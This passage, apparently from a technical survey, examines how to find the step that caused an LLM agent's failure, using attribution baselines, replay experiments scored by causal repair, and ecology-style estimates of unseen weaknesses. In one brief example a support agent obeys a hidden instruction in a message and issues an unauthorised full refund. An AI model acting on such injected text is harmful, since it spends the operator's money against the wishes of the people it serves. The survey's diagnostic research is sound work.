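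It is also unclear how much OAT gains from modelling the order of the steps. On failures from the same tool-use benchmark, OAT scored 0.42 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed steps and false alarms. A standard outlier detector that treated each step separately scored 0.41. Both did much better than GPT-5, which scored 0.18.

SOAP, a method from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, learns from failed runs instead. It assumes that most steps in a failed run are still ordinary, identifies patterns those steps share, and gives a high error score to steps that fit the patterns poorly.

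But the highest-scoring step may be a consequence of the original error. In one Who&When run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent many later steps trying to recover. SOAP therefore adjusts its scores using the language model's attention, which indicates how much each later step draws on each earlier one. If several suspicious steps draw heavily on step 12, its score rises.

SOAP identified the right step in 48% of the short runs and 34% of the long ones, using an open model with 9 billion parameters. Zheng and colleagues got similar results with commercial models, though on different samples of runs. SOAP takes less than a second per run. Surprisingly, the adjustment helped mainly on the short runs, where it raised accuracy from 39% to 48%. Accuracy rose by only one percentage point on the long runs, where an error has more time to cause further trouble.

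SOAP still relies on some labelled failures, which the researchers used to choose its settings. They set aside a fifth of each collection for this, or about 25 short runs and 12 long ones. A developer with a new agent would need a similar set or have to trust settings from another system.

### A rule that doesn't read the transcript

An attribution method's accuracy is hard to interpret without a simple guess to compare it with. Naagarajan and Streif made this comparison on SILENT-Bench, a collection of runs in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. Its failures are "silent" because the agent doesn't crash and often ends with a polite, fluent reply. Always choosing the last step as the responsible one was correct for 67% of one group of failed airline runs, 88% of another and 96% of the failed retail runs. None of the attribution methods they tested did as well on these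 three groups.

The rule works because most of these failures are omissions, which the researchers label at the point where the agent gave up, usually the end of the run. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had a decisive step that replay could verify. To find one, the researchers looked for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the required result. On a smaller set of 38 failures with a verified step, the best rule based only on a step's position was right 44% of the time. Random guessing would have scored nearly as well (42.5%) because many runs were very short.

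Some of the language models' apparent errors therefore came from defining the decisive step differently from the labelling rule. GPT-4o often chose an early mistake when the labelled step was at the end of the run. When the researchers explained the rule to another model, Mistral Small, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one group of airline runs and from 5% to 31% on another. It still did worse than always choosing the last step.

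The share of failures with a verifiable decisive step ranged from 2% for one agent on retail tasks to 87% for a different agent on telecom tasks. The first agent's share was 36% on airline tasks. For a coding agent, the share was 8% when the test was whether the official repair would still make the code pass, and 52% when the test was only whether the repair could still be applied. A benchmark should report this share because it shows how many of its labels are conventions.

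Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting an attribution method's gain over the best position-only rule:

L = Acc(f) − A_pos

The gain of a method f is Acc(f) − A_pos, where Acc(f) is the method's accuracy and A_pos is the accuracy of the best rule among always naming the first, middle or last step. The best rule is chosen on a random half of the runs and scored on the other half, and the scores are averaged over many such splits. This avoids favoring a rule that only happened to fit the test. If the last-step rule scores 96%, a method that scores 90% has a gain of −6 points.

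They applied this correction to ten published results on Who&When. The best rule for the short runs, always choosing the first step, scores 15.9%, and the best rule for the long runs, always choosing the last step, scores 12.1%. Besides *AgenTracer*, the results come from RAFFLES, CORRECT and CHIEF. RAFFLES has language models propose and check answers in a loop, CORRECT retrieves descriptions of known errors, and CHIEF maps how steps depend on one another. The last column shows whether the gain is larger than chance could easily explain.

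| Runs | Method | Accuracy | Gain in points | Clear advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | RAFFLES | 51.6% | +35.7 | Yes |
| Short | *AgenTracer*, with the correct answer | 42.9% | +27.0 | Yes |
| Short | CORRECT | 38.1% | +22.2 | Yes |
| Short | *AgenTracer*, without the answer | 37.3% | +21.4 | Yes |
| Short | Best method of Zhang and colleagues | 25.4% | +9.5 | No |
| Long | CHIEF | 29.3% | +17.2 | Yes |
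| Long | RAFFLES | 27.6% | +15.5 | Yes |
| Long | *AgenTracer* | 20.7% | +8.6 | No |
| Long | CORRECT | 17.2% | +5.1 | No |
| Long | Best method of Zhang and colleagues | 8.6% | −3.4 | No |

Comparing against three positions is lenient. Always naming the second step is right in 26.0% of the short runs, and always naming the ninth is right in 13.4% of the long ones. The best 2025 method of Zhang and colleagues scores just below this stricter baseline on the short runs too. FAMAS also scores just below it on the short runs, despite looser scoring, but still leads by a wide margin on the long runs. Claude Opus 5 and SOAP still lead by more than 20 points on both.

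This comparison matters even more for probes than for prompts, because probes are trained on labelled runs and could learn where the labels usually fall. On the short runs, Zheng and colleagues' probes scored between 37% and 48%, so position probably doesn't explain all of their success. On the long runs, they scored between 18% and 29%, which means they got only about one to four more of the 28 runs right than the ninth-step rule did.

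### Longer runs and missing information

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it read. If an agent gives a wrong figure, a reader may not be able to tell whether the agent misread a correct document or was given an incorrect one. Chen and colleagues judged that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures from these records.

The TraceElephant benchmark contains records of 220 failures that occurred naturally in three systems, including a coding agent that works alone. The records include the agents' inputs, instructions and tool results. The best method that only read the records was an agent that could search a record and open the parts it needed. Given the task's correct answer, it named the right component 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3%. Without the answer, its accuracy on the step fell to 26.1%. With the answer and the ability to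 rerun the system to check its guesses, its accuracy on the step rose to 33.3%.

Removing the inputs lowered step accuracy from 30% to 19%, and removing the system description as well lowered it to 17%. A developer who already has these records can probably improve attribution most easily by including them. Other factors also limit accuracy, though. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues discarded the inputs and still reached between 23% and 43% on two of the three systems, depending on the system and the model SOAP used.

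The responsible step is still hard to find in long runs. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 human-labelled failures. The labelled step comes a median of 48 steps before the end of the run, and more than 100 steps before it in over a quarter of runs. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of five existing methods identified the right step 13.2% of the time. A new method, which summarises parts of the run and then retrieves the original records of likely steps, reached 24.1%.

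### Injected errors and natural ones

Natural failures are slow to label, and the labels are open to dispute. *Who&When Pro* (2026) therefore creates failures with a known error by replaying the first part of a successful run exactly and then injecting the error. This produced 12,326 labelled failures from 26 benchmarks, far more than human experts could easily label.

The researchers who build such a dataset know which step they changed, but not whether the change caused the failure, because an agent that succeeded once might have failed on a second attempt anyway. Suppose an agent that continues from a certain point fails 25% of the time. If researchers inject a harmless error there, about a quarter of the runs will still fail, and the dataset will wrongly label the error as the cause. Continuing the same runs without the injected error would show how often this happens.

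Injected errors are also simpler than many natural ones. An injected failure starts with one known error, whereas 81% of the runs in TRAIL, the collection of expert-labelled transcripts mentioned earlier, contain more than one error, with an average of four per run. Injected failures also come only from tasks the agent has completed at least once, while natural failures include tasks it can't do at all. Omissions, such as never saving a report, are hard to inject by changing a single action.

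An injected error may also be easier to spot, because nothing in the agent's earlier reasoning leads up to it. An agent that makes its own mistake has often already explained why the step seems sensible. A method that looks for sudden changes of direction could therefore do well on injected errors but miss a natural mistake that follows from a bad plan.

Evidence is mixed on whether training on artificial errors carries over to natural ones. *AgenTracer* did well on Who&When after training partly on injected faults. But when Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested StepFinder, a classifier trained on artificially corrupted runs, it identified the right step in only 16% to 19% of the short Who&When runs. They had replaced the part that processes the text, which may have lowered its accuracy. A better test would compare injected and natural failures of the same agent on the same tasks, with runs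 of similar length.

Injected errors are still very useful for testing whether a method can follow an error through a long run, but less useful for estimating how often the method will be right about failures found by an automated search.

### What wrong attributions do to a grouping

A developer reading one transcript can discard a wrong attribution and look elsewhere, but with thousands of failures, nobody checks most of the attributions before using them to form groups. If a method is right half the time and its errors are independent, it will correctly attribute both failures in a pair with the same cause only 25% of the time. At 30% accuracy, the figure is 9%.

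If a method makes random errors when identifying the responsible step, failures from one weakness will be spread over many groups and the count of weaknesses will be too high. Consistent errors will merge different weaknesses and distort their sizes. For example, suppose 600 failures come from bad searches and 400 from opening the wrong files. If a method attributes all the file failures correctly but attributes half of the search failures to a harmless file error later in the run, it will report 700 file failures and only 300 search failures.

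| | True number of failures | Number after attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Bad searches | 600 | 300 |
| Wrong files | 400 | 700 |

The method is right 70% of the time, which is better than any step-level result on Who&When described here. But a developer who starts with the largest group will fix the wrong thing first. Collecting more failures won't help, because the proportions will stay the same.

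Hu and colleagues found errors of this kind in the weaker models they tested, which tended to attribute the agent's failures to the task.

Grouping failures by agent is more reliable because models identify the right agent more often than the right step, but it can't separate two weaknesses in the same agent. Choosing a wrong step with a similar mistake may also do little harm if the tester groups failures by a summary of the mistake instead of by step. In the fish bag run, a model that chose step 21 instead of step 3 would still describe the mistake as a search with the wrong description.

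Attribution can go wrong before it begins if a tester has no reliable success check and must first find the failed runs. Naagarajan and Streif built a monitor that flags runs unlike known successes. They estimate that if 5% of runs fail, only a quarter of the runs it flags will be real failures, and if 1% fail, only 6% will be. An attribution method that always names a step would then find a "decisive" mistake in hundreds of successful runs that the monitor had flagged.

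Accuracy can differ so much between weaknesses that one overall figure isn't enough to judge a grouping. A tester should check a random sample from each large group and some of the singletons, which may be misattributed failures that belong in a larger group.

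## Testing a suspected cause by changing the run and replaying it

Replay tests a suspected cause by running the agent again instead of relying on the transcript. A tester restores the run to the moment before the suspected step, changes one thing and lets the same agent continue. If the agent now succeeds much more often than it does without the change, the suspicion was at least partly right.

### Restoring a run

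In the refund run described earlier, the agent opened an outdated policy at step 3. To check whether this caused the failure, a tester would restore the documents, customer records and conversation as they stood after step 2. The tester would then open the current policy in the agent's place, show the agent the result and let it make every later decision.

The tester can restore the state from a saved copy, or start again and repeat the recorded actions. Repeating them works only if the environment responds as it did before, so Canale and Soulis check that every tool result matches the original exactly before they change anything. Luan and colleagues restart the whole system and intercept its calls. Their tool, SymTrace, returns the recorded response to each call until the chosen step, and stops if a call differs from the record. In *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover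 from errors, the simulated user writes new replies after the state is restored, because the old ones might not fit what the agent does next.

A single success may be luck, so the tester needs several continuations with the change and several without it. The unchanged continuations show how often replaying the run succeeds without the change. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), which studies a language model playing a game, uses ten of each and gives both sets the same token budget.

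### Measuring causal repair

In ReplayRCA, Canale and Soulis score a correction by the difference in success rates described earlier, which they call causal repair:

causal repair = (1/k) × Σ Y(t, a′) − (1/k) × Σ Y(t, aₜ)

aₜ is the agent's original action at step t, and a′ is the replacement. Y is 1 if a continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails, and each sum covers k continuations. Canale and Soulis set k to 5 and report the difference in percentage points.

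The run with the incomplete customer email, described earlier, shows how the placebo affects the score. Different models suggested these corrections, among others.

| Step | Replacement | Successes with replacement | Successes with original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a better email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
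| 42 | Change a refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The email was the only error in the original run, so the refund at step 42 was correct. Changing the refund ruined a run that had a good chance of recovering.

Five continuations per arm is a small sample. If the first order lookup made no difference and three of the ten continuations succeeded, all three would fall in the same arm by chance one time in six. The result for the email is stronger, since chance would produce a split as uneven as five to one only about one time in 21.

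### ReplayRCA: 62 failures and 13 models

Canale and Soulis collected failures from a simulated online retailer, where agents pay compensation for late deliveries or carry out product recalls. They kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts. They also replayed the agent's own action just before its first irreversible step, and kept the failure only if at most one of five continuations succeeded. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each.

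For each failed run, each of 13 models read the run and had to name one step and one replacement action. The model was told that the run had failed but not why. ReplayRCA discards the reasons attached to an action and shortens other text so that a model can't pass the agent a set of instructions. The table shows five of the models.

| Correction from | Success rate after correction | Causal repair |
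|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8% | +51.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 53.5% | +48.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | +42.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.7% | +36.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.5% | +32.3 |
| None (original action replayed at a random step) | 27.7% | −0.6 |

Replaying the original action at a random step led to success more than a quarter of the time. A random step often comes before the mistake, which gives the agent another chance to avoid it. Accounting for the placebo replays also changes how the models rank. Claude Fable 5.1's corrections led to success slightly more often than Claude Opus 5.5's, but more of Fable's successes would have happened without the correction, so Opus ranks higher after the adjustment.

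The ranking is weak evidence about which model is best. None of the 78 pairwise differences between the 13 models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their maximum reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 47.4 instead of 32.3.

The study gives better evidence about where corrections work. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 when it could choose any step and 28.1 when it had to act at the last one. The last-step rule that did so well on the customer-service failures that Naagarajan and Streif labelled would therefore be a poor guide to repair here. But when models chose the last step themselves, the agent succeeded 90% of the time. These were mostly runs where the agent had left out one action at the end. Replay handles some omissions well because a tester can replace the agent's decision to finish with the missing action.

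A model can also agree with the others on a step without being as good at repairing the run. GPT-6 Astra chose the other models' most popular step for 87% of the failures, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth in causal repair. A model that finds the right step may still propose the wrong action.

For five of the failures, no model made a successful repair in any continuation. Some of these may need several corrections. The 13 runs with at least three kinds of error in their final results had an average causal repair of 13 points, while runs missing only a refund and an email averaged 74.

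Individual diagnoses were unstable too. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures a second time, its overall score changed by less than four points, but it chose a different step for about a quarter of the failures. Its score on a single failure changed by 21 points on average. Grouping failures by their replay results requires reliable answers for individual failures, so one diagnosis of each may not be enough.

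### Other things to change

Besides replacing an action, Shah's tool Causal Agent Replay can make the agent choose its action again, replace a tool's result, edit the history the agent sees, or switch to another model from that step on. Making the agent choose again is the simplest test because the tester doesn't need to know the right action.

However, choosing again at a harmless early step also lets the agent choose again at every later step, so the early step can look important. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which choosing again still has a clear effect. Suppose a support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, decides to obey, pays the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Choosing again can prevent the refund at any step up to the decision to obey, but not when the agent is writing the confirmation. Shah has checked the method only on simulated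 runs with known causes.

DoVer, from Ma and colleagues, changes what an orchestrator tells the other agents. It splits a failed run into separate attempts at the task and looks in each for a mistake that could explain the failure. It then rewrites the orchestrator's plan or one of its instructions and continues the run three times. If at least two continuations succeed, DoVer accepts the explanation. It rejects the explanation if the agents followed the new instruction in at least two continuations but made little progress.

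One of DoVer's rejected explanations was that a web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, so telling it to do so again didn't help. In another case, the new instruction was to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down only once. The replay didn't show whether the explanation was wrong or the agent was just unable to follow the instruction.

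Such inconclusive results made up 61% of the tests on tasks from Who&When and 29% on an easier set. They can still help reveal a missing capability, which no change to the orchestrator's messages could supply. DoVer solved three such cases after Ma and colleagues added a missing scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to improve the attribution itself. The method inserts a message into the recorded conversation to correct the suspected mistake, then runs the agent again. It uses the new outcome to help decide which step caused the failure. On all four benchmarks tested, it located errors more accurately than other methods using the same model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that the tests also included placebo messages and corrections at the wrong step.

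### How much repair is only a second try

DoVer turned 18% of the attempts it changed on Who&When tasks into successes, 28% on the easier set and 49% on GSMPlus, a set of mathematics problems. Ma and colleagues did not compare these rates with the results of rerunning the attempts from the same points without the changes, so some of the successes may have come from trying again.

In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) made this comparison for local errors in multi-agent runs. For each of seven combinations of system and tasks, they continued 50 failed runs with the faulty step either unchanged or corrected.

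| System and tasks | Success with original step | Success with corrected step | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 |
| MathChat, MMLU | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 |
| ChatDev, MMLU | 8.0% | 35.8% | +27.8 |
| MathChat, OlympiadBench | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 |
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 |

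The last three differences could be due to chance. On GSMPlus, unchanged continuations succeeded 42% of the time, so the correction could add little. DoVer's 49% came from the same framework and problem set, though with different models and a different way of choosing steps. Most of its repairs there may have succeeded because the system got a second try, rather than because of the correction.

The large gains on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, also call for some caution because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrected steps. On a short question, a correct step from a strong model may nearly give away the answer, so the agent could succeed even if the original step hadn't caused the failure. ReplayRCA's limits on text are meant to prevent this.

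Luan and colleagues compared several kinds of repair on the 536 failed web runs described earlier.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again without help | 3 | 6.9% |
| Start again after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Start again with advice from a critic | 3 | 3.7% |
| Replay from a random step without a diagnosis | 1 | 3.7% |
| Replay from a suspicious step with specific instructions | 1 | 20.1% |

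Reflection and criticism did no better than starting again, so all of their repairs could have come from giving the agent a second try. The last method checks for four symptoms: breaking a stated constraint, repeating work without progress, ignoring an error, and acting against the plan. When it finds one, it restores the run to that point and prompts the agent with what to correct.

If replaying from a random step shows how often a replay succeeds by chance, a little under a fifth of the targeted repairs would have happened anyway. This estimate is rough because replays from some steps are more likely to succeed than replays from others. The experiment also changed the starting step and the instructions together, so we can't tell how much finding the right step contributed.

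*Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) tested the effect of location in code repair by having a language model rewrite either the part of a program that failing tests pointed to or a random part of the same size. Rewriting the suspected part succeeded 4.3% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the random part, so the tests did contain information about the fault. A completely fresh attempt succeeded more often than either. Developers should compare a repair with a fresh attempt if they only want to finish the task, but with a placebo, such as the random rewrite, if they want to find the cause.

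### Why a causal claim needs an experiment

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that establishing why an agent failed generally requires running a counterfactual. The same agent should continue from the same restored state, with only the suspected cause changed in its history. Labels from finished transcripts can't distinguish a cause from something that merely occurs alongside the failure.

In one analysis of an agent-safety benchmark, responses from online services carried the harmful content in 84.9% of successful attacks. This figure alone is not evidence that agents trust such responses too readily, because 84.6% of the tasks labelled for the analysis delivered the content that way in the first place. There was no clear difference between service responses and local files after adjustment for the type of task and attack.

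The argument is convincing for claims about a specific step in a specific run. A developer can also get causal evidence without restoring anything, by changing the agent's instructions and comparing failure rates over many new runs. That shows whether the change helps in general, but not which failures it would have prevented. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also accept an attribution method that takes less work if someone has checked it against a representative set of executed tests. This exception matters for large collections because few testers could replay every failure.

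### When identical copies behave differently

A replay helps explain the original failure only if the restored state matches the original one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with their own snapshot tool in an environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They used a fixed program in place of a language model, so that any difference had to come from the environment.

Researchers took snapshots at 24 points and compared continuations from each snapshot with the live run. The continuations differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had passed a check that they were identical, but they left out the position in the random number stream that determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, all 24 continuations matched the live run.

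The five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing them would have missed the problem. A tester has to compare at least one continuation with the original run or with a state rebuilt from the recorded actions.

The differences never changed the final grade, because the program retried any tool that failed. A language model might react differently to an unexpected tool failure, but the experiment didn't test this. Despite the error, the difference between the two arms of a placebo comparison is still valid if both start from the same restored state, although it may describe a slightly different run from the one that failed.

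Exact replay is often impossible once the model starts generating new steps. Shah notes that hosted models can give different answers even at temperature zero, partly because providers process requests in batches of varying size. Luan and colleagues exactly reproduced every step before the chosen one, but the same failure recurred in only 81% of continuations, compared with 68% when they restarted the whole task. In most cases they reused only two or three steps, so the runs still had many chances to diverge. The advantage over restarting was larger when they reused more steps.

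### Failures that are hard to replay

An agent that works on live systems may take actions that a tester can't undo, such as emailing a real customer. Websites may respond differently the next day. In one replay by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia rejected a request because there had been too many, although it had answered the same request in the original run. Replay tools also need access to the agent's internal state, which many commercial systems don't provide. Ma and colleagues needed substantial engineering to add this access to the two frameworks they used.

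Timing complicates replays of agents that operate a computer through its screen, since a click may arrive before a window has opened. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) describes retrying such replays up to three times and leaving out the failures that still couldn't be restored. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) keeps a replay only if the final state matches the recorded one. These exclusions make the remaining results more trustworthy, but they probably remove many failures caused by timing or unreliable websites, so a count of weaknesses based only on replayable failures would miss those causes.

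Replaying a run does not always show which step caused the failure, even when restoration works. *Before the Fall* describes replays of 25 natural failures of small models that used tools for tasks such as refunds and calendar entries. In 13, the chance of failure rose at some point during the run. Another five were likely to fail from the start, so no single step explained the failure. The other seven were too unstable to classify.

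Replay works best on failures that happen nearly every time, and these become rarer as agents improve. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, they found only three systematic ones in 210 attempts at 70 tasks, and none was stable enough to use. Testing less regular failures takes more continuations. If an agent fails 30% of the time from a certain point and a correction lowers this to 10%, a tester needs about 60 continuations with the correction and 60 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

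A high causal repair score also doesn't show that a correction addresses the original cause. In ReplayRCA, corrections that made the agent read something it had skipped averaged 41 points, while those that only redid the faulty operation averaged 47.

To test whether two failures share a weakness, a tester has to apply the same change to the agent's instructions, tools or settings in both runs. The tester should make the change before the mistake in each run and compare its effect with that of a placebo change. If the replay starts too late, the agent may already have acted on the wrong information, which could make a good change look useless.

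### The cost of replaying thousands of failures

Testing one suspected step with five continuations in each of two arms takes ten continuations, so testing one step in each of ProbeAgent's 1,244 failures would take 12,440. When Huang and colleagues compared agents on a shared set of tasks, the agents' averages ranged from 112,000 to 3.49 million input tokens per run. At those rates, 12,440 full-length continuations would use between 1.4 billion and 43 billion input tokens. Starting partway through each run would reduce that total, though testing several steps per failure would require more continuations.

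The whole ReplayRCA project, including its pilots and a separate experiment, used 822 million input tokens and 6,258 continuations. Its agents were small models, and Canale and Soulis estimate that the strongest models would need 10 to 100 times as much computing per correction. Huang, Narechania and Sinha replayed a random sample of runs because replaying all of them would have cost too much.

### Replaying a few members of each group

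Testers can run fewer replays by grouping the failures first and replaying only a few from each group. The tester picks members at random, makes the same kind of correction in each and compares the results with those of a placebo. If the correction helps every sampled member, the tester keeps the group. If it helps some but clearly doesn't help others, the group probably mixes different causes and needs splitting.

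Trying a correction designed for another group would also help. A general reminder to work carefully might improve many runs, whatever caused them to fail. If the other group's correction works as well as the group's own, the result is not evidence that the group's runs share a particular weakness.

A small sample may not reveal that a group's failures have different causes. Suppose 28 of a group's 40 failures share a cause and the other 12 don't. Three randomly chosen failures would all come from the 28 about a third of the time, and the whole group would appear to share one cause. Including some failures from the edge of the group, where the grouping is least certain, would make mistakes easier to find.

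Replaying only a few failures from each group avoids more replays when the groups are large. With 20 large groups, replaying three failures from each means replaying only 60. ProbeAgent's 565 groups include 361 that contain a single failure. Replaying all of those and up to three failures from each larger group could require replaying up to 973 of the 1,244 failures. With groups this small, a tester would do better to replay failures from pairs of similar groups and merge the groups that respond to the same correction.

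No published study appears to have tested this compromise. ProbeAgent's sibling tasks come closest, but they check whether an error recurs in new tasks and don't correct the original runs. A direct test would be to replay every run in several large groups and calculate how often a random sample of three would have led to the same decision as replaying the whole group.

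## Estimating how many weaknesses a failure count represents

Replaying failures can confirm that a group belongs together, but it can't reveal weaknesses that no run has exposed. A tester deciding whether to stop needs an estimate of how many unexposed weaknesses remain.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in an area. Researchers in one rainforest survey collected 129,494 arthropods from 6,144 species. Any such survey misses some species, and ecologists estimate how many from the number of species seen only once or twice. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to software testing.

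Each agent failure can be treated as a sighting, and each group of failures as a species. Testers can learn more about what they have missed from small groups than from large ones, which almost any search would have found. If many groups have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared at all.

### The chance that the next failure is new

Alan Turing devised the simplest estimate while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953:

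chance that the next failure opens a new group ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of singletons and n is the number of failures. To justify the estimate, we can remove each failure in turn and treat it as the next to arrive. It looks new only if it was a singleton, because removing it leaves its group empty. So f₁ of the n failures look new.

Böhme tried the estimate on the fuzzer AFL, counting each path through an image-processing program as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared only once. That put the chance of an input taking a new path at about 7 in a million, or one new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared only once, and the estimate fell to one new path every 15 minutes.

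The time since the last discovery is a far less reliable guide, though many testers would use it instead. AFL's latest path was 18 minutes old at the 12-hour mark and only 31 seconds old at the 24-hour mark, even though new paths had become about ten times rarer.

A tester can also divide the number of singletons by the number of runs, including successful ones, which is more useful to someone paying for runs. If 5,000 runs produced 1,000 failures and 12 of those were singletons, the chance of finding a new group is 1.2% per failure but 0.24% per run. At that rate, finding the next new group would take about 420 runs.

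Dividing the number of singletons by the number of runs can give a wrong estimate when one run contains several failures, as in ProbeAgent's counts. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give the example of a program whose hundredth run takes a rare route and reaches about a thousand new pieces of code. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, but a probability can't exceed 1. They instead count the runs that contain at least one singleton, which gives 3 in 100. On eight real programs, this reduced the median error to a fifth of what it had been.

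### A lower bound on the number of groups

The ecologist Anne Chao's 1984 estimate, called Chao1, puts a lower bound on the total number of groups, seen and unseen:

total ≥ S + f₁² / (2 f₂)

S is the number of groups found so far, and f₂ is the number that contain exactly two failures. If f₂ is zero, the second term becomes f₁(f₁ − 1) / 2.

The formula is exact, on average, when all the rare weaknesses are equally common. Suppose each produces λ failures on average in a sample of this size. The numbers of these weaknesses that appear zero times, once and twice are then in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the middle term and dividing by twice the last gives λ²/λ², or 1, which is the term for weaknesses that haven't appeared.

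If some rare weaknesses are much rarer than others, the true total is higher than the formula gives. There is no matching upper bound. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) describes Chao's argument that the remaining probability could always belong to any number of extremely rare species. For example, a 1.2% chance of finding a new weakness could come from ten unseen weaknesses or ten thousand.

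The chance of a new group is therefore easier to estimate than the number of groups. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) illustrates this with 15 answers from a language model to the same question. The answers formed six groups, with 8, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 members. The paper assumes that 21 other answers were possible, with a combined probability of 21%. The formula for a new group gives 3/15, or 20%, which is close to the assumed 21%. Chao's bound is about 8 groups, far below the assumed total of 27.

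Small samples also make both estimates unstable. If a sixteenth answer had repeated one of the three singletons, the estimated chance of a new answer would have fallen from 20% to 12.5%. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that pulls the estimate towards 50% when singletons make up much of the sample.

Other researchers have applied these methods to what language models know or mean. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how much a model knows but hasn't yet expressed in its answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers could have, and points out that one common estimate of the total breaks down when every answer is in its own group. A tester who groups failures too finely would have the same problem.

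### The same 1,000 failures at two grains

Suppose a tester groups the same 1,000 failures twice, once coarsely and once finely. The coarse grouping puts all runs that end without saving a file into one group. The fine grouping has a separate group for each kind of mistake the agent made, such as never trying to save or ignoring an error message.

| | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Groups found | 40 | 300 |
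| Groups with one failure (f₁) | 12 | 210 |
| Groups with two failures (f₂) | 5 | 40 |
| Chance that the next failure opens a new group | 1.2% | 21% |
| Lower bound on the total number of groups | about 54 | about 851 |
| New groups expected in the next 1,000 failures | about 8 | about 175 |

The last row uses a formula from ecology that Böhme also adopts. The formula assumes that the lower bound is the true total and gives the number of missing groups expected to appear as the sample grows.

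The search is nearly finished under the coarse grouping, but it has found at most about a third of the groups under the fine one. Both can be true because a failure can be a new variety of a familiar mistake.

Luck in sampling can't explain the gap. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, gives a formula for the error when failures are independent:

typical error ≈ √{ [2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)] / n }

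The typical error is about 0.5 percentage points for the coarse grouping and 1.6 points for the fine one. For 1,000 independent failures, it can't exceed about 2.5 points, however common or rare the groups are. Switching between the coarse and fine groupings changed the estimate by almost 20 points.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in real data. The researchers collected short instructions that might improve a prompt, such as "no filler words", and estimated how many different ones existed. They had 180 instructions for each of five benchmarks and grouped them by shared words. When two instructions had to share at least half of their combined vocabulary to be grouped together, nearly every instruction was its own group, and the estimated chance that the next one would form a new group stayed near 100%. When they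 had to share only a quarter, Chao's bound was between about 191 and 550, depending on the benchmark.

The bound also depended on how the instructions were collected. On one benchmark, it was 337 when a small model proposed the instructions and 1,061 when a frontier model did. The 337 came from three batches, and leaving out one batch at a time gave bounds from 159 to 498. A bound calculated from one search can therefore look much more precise than it is.

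In ProbeAgent, 361 of the 1,244 failures were singletons, meaning each was the only one in its group. That would give a 29% chance that the next failure falls in a new group, or about 40% under ProbeAgent's stricter margin. Both estimates pool failures from 22 configurations, so they don't apply to any one agent.

### A few large groups can dominate

A list of 40 groups may suggest 40 problems of similar importance. The effective number of groups, also called the inverse Simpson index, takes their sizes into account:

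effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Each p is one group's share of the failures. The sum in the denominator is the chance that two randomly drawn failures belong to the same group. Ten equally sized groups have an effective number of 10, and the number is close to 1 if one group has nearly all the failures.

Suppose the three largest coarse groups contain 500, 200 and 100 of the 1,000 failures, and the next 20 contain about nine each. The effective number is 3.3. If each group has a single cause, a developer who fixes the causes of the three largest would prevent 80% of the failures.

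The effective number also depends on how finely the failures are grouped. If the ten largest fine groups contain 40 failures each and the next 40 contain about eight each, the effective number is about 53. It barely depends on singletons, and removing all 12 from the coarse grouping lowers it only from 3.3 to 3.2. A tester can therefore trust it even when the small groups are doubtful, but can't use it to estimate how many weaknesses have not yet been found, because that estimate relies on the singletons.

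The effective number can rise even when the agent improves. If the developer fixes the largest coarse group and nothing else changes, the agent has half as many failures, but the effective number rises from 3.3 to 4.8 because the remaining failures are spread more evenly across groups.

### When the search learns from its results

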